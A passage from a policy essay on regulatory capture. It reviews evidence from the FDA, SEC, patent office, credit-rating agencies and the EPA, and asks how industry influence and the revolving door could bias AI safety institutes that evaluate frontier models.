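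Lack of information also can't explain why the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA allowed the flights because it had warned pilots and trusted Boeing's timetable for delivering new software within months.

AI testers are better placed than the FAA's training officials in one respect, because they give the model tasks themselves and see what it does. But only the developer can tell them whether the version they tested is the one it will release, what its own staff found, and whether further training changed the model after the test. Such further training is the closest parallel to MCAS. An institute could test a model competently, publish an accurate report, and still mislead the public because the product had since changed.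 Developers also decide what the testers may examine, which gives them a kind of leverage that Boeing lacked, since Boeing needed the FAA's certificate to sell the aircraft.

Companies' control of information came up as a problem in nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although publishing some of that information was still normal in the industry at the time. Another feared "stonewalling or slow-walking" when officials ask questions. Dickinson notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people with expertise, and the dominant companies have much of it. Hiring experts into government doesn't completely solve this. In a policy brief for Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, von Knebel notes that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks.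 Secondments from industry (temporary postings of company staff) can bring that knowledge into government, but they also open a revolving door between government and industry.

### Too much to read

A company can also gain control by supplying too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wendy Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules, mainly using examples from the Environmental Protection Agency's work on pollution and toxic substances.

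The law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, but doesn't limit how much they can send. A party that sends a thousand pages doesn't pay for the staff time needed to read them. Courts, by contrast, limit the length and even the type size of lawyers' appeal briefs. Wagner calls the lack of such limits on submissions to agencies "filter failure". A well-funded company can keep sending comments, memos and technical appendices, and court rulings encourage it to submit too much rather than too little.

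The agency's staff struggle to keep up, but Wagner worries even more about everyone else. A public-interest group has to pay someone to read the same material, and as the issues grow more technical, the group has a harder time explaining to donors why they should care. Some groups drop out halfway through. The agency then hears almost entirely from the industry, which is also the only side likely to sue. The agency's staff will probably give way on some points, and if they are short of time, they may even be relieved when the industry offers to draft the text.

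None of this requires a weak or corrupt official. Wagner argues that it can happen when staff are determined to resist, and even when the companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. This fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. A company that floods an agency with information to exhaust its opponents would meet that requirement, but one whose lawyers are merely thorough would not, even though the resulting rule could be the same.

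AI safety institutes are less exposed to information overload than the Environmental Protection Agency because they write few binding rules, which leaves companies little to sue over. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the problem, noting that many companies had commented on NIST's voluntary risk framework. The EU AI Office is a more likely target. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models, and a small charity would have struggled to follow every round.

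Legislators face a related difficulty. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. An institute with a hundred technical staff has the expertise for such arguments, but most of its potential critics don't.

### Fees and deadlines

Many regulators are partly funded by the companies they regulate. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on taxpayers to fund its reviews of new medicines, which often took more than two years. Patients' groups, especially those representing people with AIDS, were as angry about the delays as the drug companies were. Congress then let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. The fee now exceeds $4 million. In return, the agency committed to a goal of acting on most standard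 applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and on urgent ones within six.

Fees from drug companies now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so any influence the fees have on approvals is indirect. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If the agency kept missing its deadlines, it would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers. Reviewers can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, but then they have to justify the refusal. If they are unsure as the date approaches, approval is often easier.

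In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's drug approvals bunched together in the last weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

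Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large. FDA staff disputed the team's data and said their own analysis showed no significant difference. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that the deadlines cut short discussion in the last stages of a review. The evidence that deadlines lower the quality of some decisions is fairly good, though not conclusive.

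The public may still have gained overall. In 2008, a team led by the economist Tomas Philipson estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it put the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn at 56,000 years. On those figures, this would at worst be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the benefit to the public exceeded the harm. It may not be capture at all, since patients also wanted faster access.

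Fees do more damage when companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings institutions could move to a different federal supervisor by changing their legal form, and their fees moved with them. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls the Office of Thrift Supervision perhaps the worst offender among the agencies of that period. The office seemed to advertise lax oversight to attract fee-paying institutions, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital so that its finances looked stronger than they were. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

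AISI and its American counterpart run on public money, so developers have less financial influence over them. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would increase developers' influence over oversight by letting them pay the evaluators who check their models. The draft bans payments that depend on the result, but that would not fully solve the problem. The FDA's fee doesn't depend on the result either, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again has an incentive to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did.

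AI testers also face deadline pressure, even when no fees are involved, because the developer chooses the launch date. A tester who feels uneasy about a model three days before launch has less power to act than an FDA reviewer, who can refuse to approve a drug.

### Identity, status and friendship

American bank regulators spent much of the two decades before the 2008 crisis loosening rules in ways that banks wanted. Kwak doubts that self-interest explains all of it. Many officials sincerely believed that freer financial markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get, and respected economists agreed with them. To explain why officials accepted a contested theory that happened to suit the banks, Kwak proposes three social mechanisms that can influence people who would never take a bribe.

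People trust those they see as members of their own group. Kwak cites experiments in which participants gave more money to members of their group even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random, and one in which Swiss officers in training trusted men from their own platoon more. Bank regulators and bank lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers. Kwak writes that in 2010 a visitor from a bank's main federal regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook him for an official of the new consumer protection bureau.

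Status can also lead overseers to favour a company. In one experiment, participants made more generous offers to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. Before the financial crisis, bankers were rich and glamorous, and Nobel laureates had championed the theories behind their products. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new ones with famous supporters.

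Personal relationships matter even without shared identity or admiration, because people dislike making trouble for someone they will see again tomorrow. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Waldman, who felt more sympathetic to US Treasury officials after a friendly meeting with them and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little." Banks can keep up this sort of contact for years, while consumer groups tend to appear when an issue is in the news. After Congress passed financial reforms in 2010, the chairman of the commission that regulates derivatives said that more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

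The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the largest American banks, and many of its examiners worked inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong. In a confidential report, Beim found that the examiners were too deferential to the banks, and so less aggressive in looking for problems and insisting on solutions. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

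This is stronger evidence than laboratory games, since it comes from people describing their own workplace. But Beim gathered their testimony after a disaster, when everyone was looking for an explanation. Beim also found that New York Fed staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their warnings. The banks had not created that fear, and it could have made supervision timid even without their influence.

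Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. In 2011 it hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra to help examine Goldman Sachs, and fired her seven months later. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. But she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014, so outsiders had more to go on than her word against her employer's.

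Kwak concedes that usually nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because an official who adopts the industry's view can nearly always give a respectable reason for doing so. Kwak also accepts that cultural capture may not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

Culture may make AI testers more or less likely to favour developers. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom took the job to protect the environment. People who join an AI safety institute because they fear the technology may be just as hard for the industry to win over. But developers' safety teams attract people with the same fears, and often the same friends. Developers also have higher status than testers, much as banks do compared with their regulators, because they pay more and have models that nobody else has seen.

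### Seventeen interviews about AI

Wei and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how these channels work in AI policy. In their 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, they showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy, asked whether anything was missing, and then asked which mattered most at the time. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently. The table below gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel as important, where Wei and colleagues report that number.

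| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories, or supplying computing power they can't afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
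| Status | 7 | Deference to executives and to "builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's pledge to fund candidates who share its views |
| Information overload | 1 | A large volume of industry comments on NIST's risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possible delaying tactics in bodies that write AI standards |

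Experts were more worried about companies setting the policy agenda than about the revolving door, which gets much of the attention in public debate but was not among the six channels they named most often. Some interviewees thought that developers' voluntary safety policies had in effect set the agenda for regulation, because legislators start from whatever the companies already do. Another said that developers steer attention toward text and image generation and away from policing or military uses. If developers' policies also determine which dangers an institute treats as serious, even careful testers may never look for others.

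The figure for academic capture matters because an institute may turn to academics for a second opinion. One researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reaches a similar view of the industry's arguments. It maps how the AI industry interferes with regulation. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The paper also treats contentious readings of privacy, copyright and competition law as a mechanism of capture, which is broader than most definitions. A company can defend a doubtful reading of copyright law in court without influencing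 any regulator.

Interviews suit this subject because most of the important conversations happen in private, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described tactics that no public register would reveal. However, the counts show only how many experts considered a channel important, and an expert can easily overestimate a visible tactic and miss a hidden one. Agenda-setting was mentioned fifteen times and information overload once, but this does not mean that agenda-setting does fifteen times as much harm. Seeing a table of mechanisms beforehand may also have prompted some of the experts' answers.

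The choice of experts also matters. Wei and colleagues did not select them at random and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people in civil society, including think tanks and a foundation. Only two were with people who had a government background, a current and a former congressional staffer, so no interviewee worked at a testing body. AISI was about three months old at the time. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks, but hardly any AI regulators existed then.

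Interviews cannot establish what officials would have done without the industry's influence. To find that out, researchers need to compare recorded decisions across officials or over time. Career moves are one of the few channels of influence they can study this way, because employment histories are often public and the decisions sometimes are too.

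## Measuring capture through regulators' careers

When an official joins a company they used to oversee, researchers can check whether the official's past decisions favoured it. If officials trade leniency for jobs, those who leave should have been softer on the firms that later hired them. If the stronger influence is the schooling effect, the incentive to build and display expertise that employers will pay for, they should have been stricter or more accurate than colleagues who stayed.

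The schooling effect isn't always good for the public. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that it may lead officials to favour needlessly complex rules, because employers will pay more for someone who understands them.

Both incentives can affect the same official, who might be strict with nine companies but lenient with a tenth, where a friend has mentioned a vacancy. A study comparing this official with colleagues would find unusual strictness, while one comparing the official's treatment of each company would find favouritism toward the tenth. Much of the apparent disagreement in this research comes from this difference in method.

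### Favours to a future employer

To detect favours, researchers need to know who made each decision, which firm it affected and where the official went next. The US Patent and Trademark Office is one of the few agencies that publish enough data to work this out. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that some of those examiners later joined.

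Patent examiners have a clear financial reason to leave. After two years they typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney in private practice can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners also have a lot of freedom in their decisions. A supervisor must approve each one, but supervisors are busy and approve most with little scrutiny.

Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's grant rate for the future employer with the same examiner's rate for other law firms, and adjusted for each firm's usual success. They did this because some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms write better applications. Examiners could not easily do favours by picking out strong applications, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised group.

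With all these adjustments, examiners were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the applicant's law firm later hired them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points. Less demanding analyses gave estimates of up to 11.9 points. The overall grant rate was 63 percent.

Several further results make it less likely that examiners simply admired a firm's work, granted its applications for that reason and then applied for a job there. Examiners were about 5 points more generous to other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, where they might also have hoped to work. The favour to the eventual employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when more firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their college, which they had chosen before they saw any applications.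 Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality.

This is the best evidence that officials favour the firms they hope to join, but it doesn't show that anyone struck a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone they could soon ask for a job. The law firms may have done nothing except advertise vacancies, so in Carpenter and Moss's terms, the study provides much stronger evidence of a shift in the industry's favour than of deliberate action by the industry.

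Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts face a similar temptation to regulators. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and they often leave to work for firms they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts who were about to change jobs inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings. The method would understate the inflation if the other agencies had a similar bias towards the same firms.

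### Rewards for skill

Rating analysts also provide some of the best evidence for the schooling effect. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors) between 2000 and 2009. Of them, 27 percent later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated. A separate team at Moody's revised ratings after they were issued, so Kempf measured each analyst's error by the size of the team's corrections.

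An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time was 78 percent more likely to be hired by a leading bank. Kempf tested whether the prospect of such a job made analysts work harder by looking at periods when their chances changed for reasons outside their control, such as a hiring boom at investment banks. When the likelihood of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

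But the same analysts also did some favours. Optimism about a bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, though general optimism did not improve an analyst's job prospects. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's. Patent examiners showed a similar mixture. Patents granted by examiners who later left drew 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except where a future or prospective employer was involved.

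Kempf's comparison ranks analysts against others at the same agency, so it cannot detect leniency that they all shared. This limitation matters for any small expert body. Ratings of securitised debt before the 2008 financial crisis were badly wrong across the industry, so an analyst could be the most accurate at Moody's and still be far too generous.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to gain from being tough. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. Because 93 percent of the cases settled, counting wins would have been uninformative, so the researchers recorded the damages, whether the SEC lawyer referred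 the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the company's chief executive.

Lawyers who left the SEC for private firms had obtained higher damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from the rest. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had obtained 28 percent higher damages than those who joined a median firm. Criminal cases and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely. These firms apparently wanted lawyers who had shown how much harm the SEC could do to a client.

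On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among future specialists who were based in Washington or who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who tried to please a future employer by not bringing a case. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this earlier leniency by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. The lawyers were no more lenient in those cases, but the test is indirect, because the SEC's records don't show whether lawyers held back cases to please future employers.

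In a smaller sample, they also found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. This is mildly reassuring for AISI, which recruits from developers, but the comparison is imperfect because a law firm has many clients, while an AI developer has its own models to defend.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi had no record of bank regulators' individual decisions, so they studied staff movements. They collected about 35,000 career histories from a professional networking site and compared them with severe enforcement orders against banks, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice. When enforcement was intense, slightly more regulators left for the private sector and many more people joined the agencies. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left at those times. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with schooling, meaning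 that people might join to learn the new rules and leave once that knowledge is valuable.

This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies, and it isn't conclusive. A bank that has just received a severe order needs people who can help it comply, so it might hire former regulators whether or not they had been strict. There could also be many favours to particular banks that don't show up in the totals. The study gives stronger evidence that good staff are hard to keep. About 88 percent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 percent of those who started two decades later did. Regulators with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others.

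### What the new employer is paying for

Officials have a reason to be strict if their next employer values skill, because good work in office then improves their prospects. If the employer instead wants friends in government, officials do better by being helpful and well liked.

Lobbying records can be used to estimate how much a lobbyist's political connections are worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied people who had worked for members of Congress and then joined lobbying firms. American law requires these firms to report their revenue from each client and name the lobbyists who did the work. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop occurred within six months, and revenue did not recover.

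The lobbyists knew as much about Congress the day after the senator left as the day before, so a loss of expertise cannot explain the drop. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared them with lobbyists whose former employers were still in office, and controlled for changes in each party's fortunes. The losses were largest when the departing senator had served on the powerful finance or appropriations committees. For former aides to members of the House of Representatives, the average effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

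The study shows that clients pay for access to powerful people, but not that the access changed any law or that the lobbyists did anyone a favour while they were still on a senator's staff. The sample is also fairly small, with only 88 lobbyists whose former senator left office.

Investors seem to value former regulators too. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced hiring a former regulator. Investors could be valuing the regulators' expertise or their contacts.

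### Why the results differ

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) notes that research on the revolving door reaches different conclusions for different agencies. Differences between the jobs at those agencies could explain this. The table compares those jobs with that of an AI evaluator, a technical specialist who tests models at an institute.

| Official | Who decides | Who can see the work | Usual next employer | Main pattern |
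|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Mostly one person | The applicant's law firm, which sees the examiner's name | Patent law firms | Softer on future employers |
| Credit-rating analyst | An analyst whom researchers can identify | The public, including later corrections | Investment banks and other rated firms | More accurate overall, with some favours to the future employer |
| SEC trial lawyer | Lawyers named in court records | The public, once the SEC files a case | Law firms that defend companies | Tougher, if joining a specialist firm |
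| Bank regulator | Examiners and their agency | Ratings are confidential, severe orders public | Banks and other private firms | More departures when enforcement is intense |
| AI evaluator | Usually a team | The developer, and only sometimes the public | A few developers | Unknown |

An official can do a firm a favour only if the decision is theirs to make. Patent examiners make such decisions, and the firm that benefits knows which examiner was responsible. If an SEC lawyer settled a strong case for too little money, a judge, opposing lawyers and possibly the press would see the settlement, and any of them might notice the favour.

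When officials' work is visible, they can also show their skill to employers other than the one they are dealing with. A large award of damages impresses law firms that defend companies, but a well-reasoned rejection of a patent application is seen mostly by the firm whose client has just lost, and that firm may not welcome it.

Strictness also shows more skill in some jobs than in others. Finding a flaw that everyone else missed is impressive. Refusing to approve something when the evidence is unclear may be the right decision, but it doesn't prove that the official is clever.

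An AI evaluator does both kinds of work, finding weaknesses in a model's safeguards and judging whether they are serious enough to delay a launch. Developers also employ people to find these weaknesses, so an evaluator who finds one demonstrates a skill that developers hire for. The schooling effect should therefore be strong when evaluators look for weaknesses and weaker when they judge how serious those weaknesses are. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer could be very good at finding weaknesses and still agree too readily that the danger is manageable. No study has tested this, but it suggests that counting the weaknesses an institute finds would miss leniency in judging them, which is more worrying.

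### Fifty evaluators

Suppose an institute has 50 evaluators, ten of whom later join a developer, and a researcher can give each of the 50 a score for strictness. The obvious test compares the average score of the ten with that of the 40 who did not join one. By convention, researchers want no more than a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, and at least an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting one that does. The smallest gap that meets both conditions, measured in standard deviations of the scores, is about:

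2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/40) = 0.99

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent risk, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. The test can reliably detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more. With a gap that size, if the scores followed a bell curve, the average evaluator who joined a developer would be more lenient than about 84 percent of those who did not.

Real effects are probably much smaller. If the true gap were 0.3 standard deviations, the test would detect it only about one time in seven, so a researcher who found no significant gap would have learned very little. An estimate has to reach about 0.69 standard deviations to count as statistically significant, so a researcher who did detect the gap would probably report more than twice its true size.

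To detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 4,900 evaluators, 980 of whom had joined developers. AISI has far fewer evaluators than that. The effect among the rating analysts was also 0.1 standard deviations, but the comparison is loose because their standard deviation measures the spread across ratings, not across people.

Tabakovic and Wollmann avoided part of this problem by comparing decisions made by the same examiner, which removes stable differences between examiners. This was possible because each examiner decides many applications. AISI, however, has tested a little over 30 models since 2023, so few evaluators can have judged more than a handful from any one developer.

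Team authorship makes an evaluator's leniency even harder to detect. If five evaluators contribute equally to a report and one is a standard deviation too lenient, the team's average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. This gives the public some protection, because one ambitious evaluator can do less harm. But a researcher who has only the final report cannot tell who argued for the milder wording.

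Often the researcher would not have the report, because developers receive findings that the public never sees. A developer that may later hire an evaluator can then see how lenient the evaluator was, while outsiders cannot. In this respect evaluators are more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, except that the patent office eventually publishes its decisions.

The small number of developers also makes this test less reliable. A patent examiner who wants to join one law firm still judges applications from hundreds of others, so the examiner's treatment of that firm can be compared with its treatment of the rest. An AI evaluator might be happy to work for any of three or four leading developers and so go easy on all of them. Evaluators who stay at the institute may have had the same hopes but received no offer. Both groups would then be lenient, the gap between them would be close to zero,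 and the test would miss a serious problem at the institute.

Comparing an institute's evaluations of American models with its evaluations of Chinese models with published weights might show different treatment without showing the cause. Few British or American evaluators expect to work for DeepSeek, so if their institute judged the Chinese models more harshly than American ones with similar abilities, job prospects could be the reason. National loyalty, political instructions or the testers' freer access to open models could also explain the difference.

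### What an institute can still count

No one appears to have published a count of staff moves between AI safety institutes and frontier developers, in either direction. The Revolving Door Project's list covers a whole administration and does not measure turnover at one testing centre.

A researcher could make a rough count from public career profiles, as Lucca, Seru and Trebbi did for banking. This might take only days for an institute with a hundred or so people to trace. The count would miss anyone without a public profile, and people in security work may have good reasons not to keep one. An institute could produce a complete count from its own personnel records and publish it without naming anyone.

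The most useful figures would be the number of people who arrived from each developer and the number who left for each one, alongside the total number of technical staff. If 12 people left in a year and nine went to the same company, every remaining evaluator would know where their next job was likely to come from. That pattern would be a reason to re-examine that company's tests, though it would not prove that anyone had been lenient. It would also be visible in data on far fewer people than a statistical test requires.

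The institute should also measure the time between an evaluator's last day working on a developer's model and their first day at that developer. Counting from the date of resignation could leave out a long period of unrelated work before it. Recruitment for a senior technical post usually takes weeks, so if the gap is shorter than that, the evaluator was probably discussing the job while still testing the developer's model. Notice periods and cooling-off periods can lengthen the gap without changing when the talks began, so the institute should also record the date the evaluator first reported the talks.

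Recusals, in which an evaluator steps aside from a test because of a conflict of interest, help to interpret those dates. If several staff moved quickly to developers and none recused themselves, either their job talks happened not to overlap with relevant tests or the institute failed to ask them the right questions. A high number of recusals is harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff report conflicts honestly or that so many are seeking work at developers that the institute struggles to find neutral evaluators.

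None of these figures measures the quality of the testing itself. To measure that, an institute could copy the feature of Moody's that made Kempf's study possible, a separate team that checks earlier judgements. A second group of evaluators could reassess a sample of completed tests from the original logs, with the developer's name removed where possible, and record how often they would have reached a harsher conclusion. Experienced evaluators might recognise a model from its writing style, and the second group would have career hopes of their own. But the institute could then use scores that did not depend on the people who ran the tests to compare the work of evaluators who later joined the developer with the rest.

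## Measuring capture through comments, meetings and decisions

Career records show who might have had a reason to favour a company. Researchers can also look for favouritism directly by comparing what companies told an agency with what the agency then did. American regulators leave good records for this because the law generally requires them to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone, consider those comments and explain the final version. AI safety institutes seldom make rules, but they write reports and may revise them after hearing from the developer, so researchers could use some of the same methods to study them.

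### Who comments and what changes

The simplest method is to compare the comments on a proposed rule with the changes in the final one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006) for more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when they made up a larger share of the comments.

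Unequal numbers of comments are weak evidence of capture, since the companies that must obey a rule have the most reason to comment. Changes to the rules are stronger evidence, but businesses may have won them by making better arguments. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes later work by Daniel Carpenter and coauthors, who found that agencies reuse more text from wealthier organisations. Companies worth more than $10 billion used about 1,000 technical terms in their comments, while smaller companies used about 100. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words from that comment appearing in the final rule. Carpenter's team concluded that this technical and legal sophistication, which money can buy, explains much of the bias. An official who adopts the best-argued comment may be doing the job properly, even if only rich companies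 can afford to write it.

*Comments that Count* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about letters on the SEC's corporate governance rules. The SEC was more likely to cite letters from public companies and to move toward their position, particularly when they wanted changes that favoured managers. But Walters (2019) followed every petition (a formal request to make or change a rule) to three agencies from 2000 to 2016 and found little sign of outright capture. Businesses may have petitioned more than others, but the agencies were largely unresponsive and even-handed. When they did act, they tended to soften existing rules a little at a time, which probably helped businesses.

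### Contacts before a proposal

An agency has usually made its main choices by the time the public can comment. A court may make the agency start again if the final rule differs too much from the proposal, so officials try to settle the hard points before publishing the proposal. They generally don't have to record whom they talk to at this stage.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded many of these early contacts anyway, so Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) could count them in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. They studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution, each for a different industry, such as coke ovens or boat building. Before the EPA published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. It had another 86 exchanges with industry through formal requests for information. Once the comment period opened, industry sent 81 percent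 of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent.

The EPA then made about 13 significant changes to each rule, and 83 percent of them weakened it. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Some of these figures are shaky. The EPA seldom named the commenter who prompted a change, so the student coders assumed that industry had requested every one that weakened a rule. The coders often disagreed about how to classify the changes. On the hardest category, their reliability score was 0.36, far below the 0.75 that Wagner and colleagues used as a benchmark. The counts also treat all changes alike, so a small adjustment to a deadline has the same weight as an exemption for a whole class of factories.

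The early contacts have an innocent explanation too. The EPA had to base its limits on the cleanest plants in each industry, and the companies knew how those plants worked. The agency started more than a third of the informal written exchanges.

The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to retreat, though Wagner and colleagues doubt this. A court considers each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for compromising elsewhere. They also point out that six of the rules were litigated to a judgment, and environmental groups won five of those cases. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the judges compared the rules with the statute, a benchmark that counting comments doesn't provide.

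Counting contacts can also miss influence from the other side. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, after lawsuits probably brought by environmental groups. Those groups had a large effect on when the rules appeared, but almost none of it shows up in the comments.

Some lobbying aims to stop a rule from being proposed at all, as Yackee (2012) notes in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*. If it succeeds, there is no proposed text to compare. At an AI safety institute, the equivalent would be a test that nobody ran because a developer objected to the idea.

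Lobbyists can also bypass the agency and go to the White House, which reviews many American rules before they take effect. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the reviewers, while lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such effect. An investigator who read only the American testing centre's correspondence could miss a developer's request to the White House.

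### Charities that agree with their donors

Officials tend to discount what a company says about a rule that would cost it money. They may listen more to a charity or a research group with no obvious stake, so a company gains if such a group makes the same argument.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied American rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 by matching comments from 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits with tax records of grants from the companies' foundations. A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. This estimate compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest, such as a hospital's interest in drug regulation, cannot explain it.

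After a donation, the nonprofit's comment also became more similar to the donor's. The researchers measured similarity by turning each comment into a list of numbers that reflected its vocabulary and calculating how closely the lists matched. They also adjusted for each organisation's usual style, in case two groups wrote in the same jargon. Donations made after the comments had no significant link with similarity. A separate test of tone found no sign that nonprofits were using a donor's words to argue against that donor.

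Finally, they looked at the agency's published discussion of each final rule. In simplified form, their model was:

similarity to the agency's discussion = company's average + rule's average + β × (a recent grantee also commented) + remainder

The two averages account for companies that agencies always echo and for rules whose discussion echoes everyone. β, the extra similarity when a company's grantee also commented, was about 0.16 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move a company from the median to about the 56th percentile. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the company's name also appeared 33 percent more often when its grantee commented.

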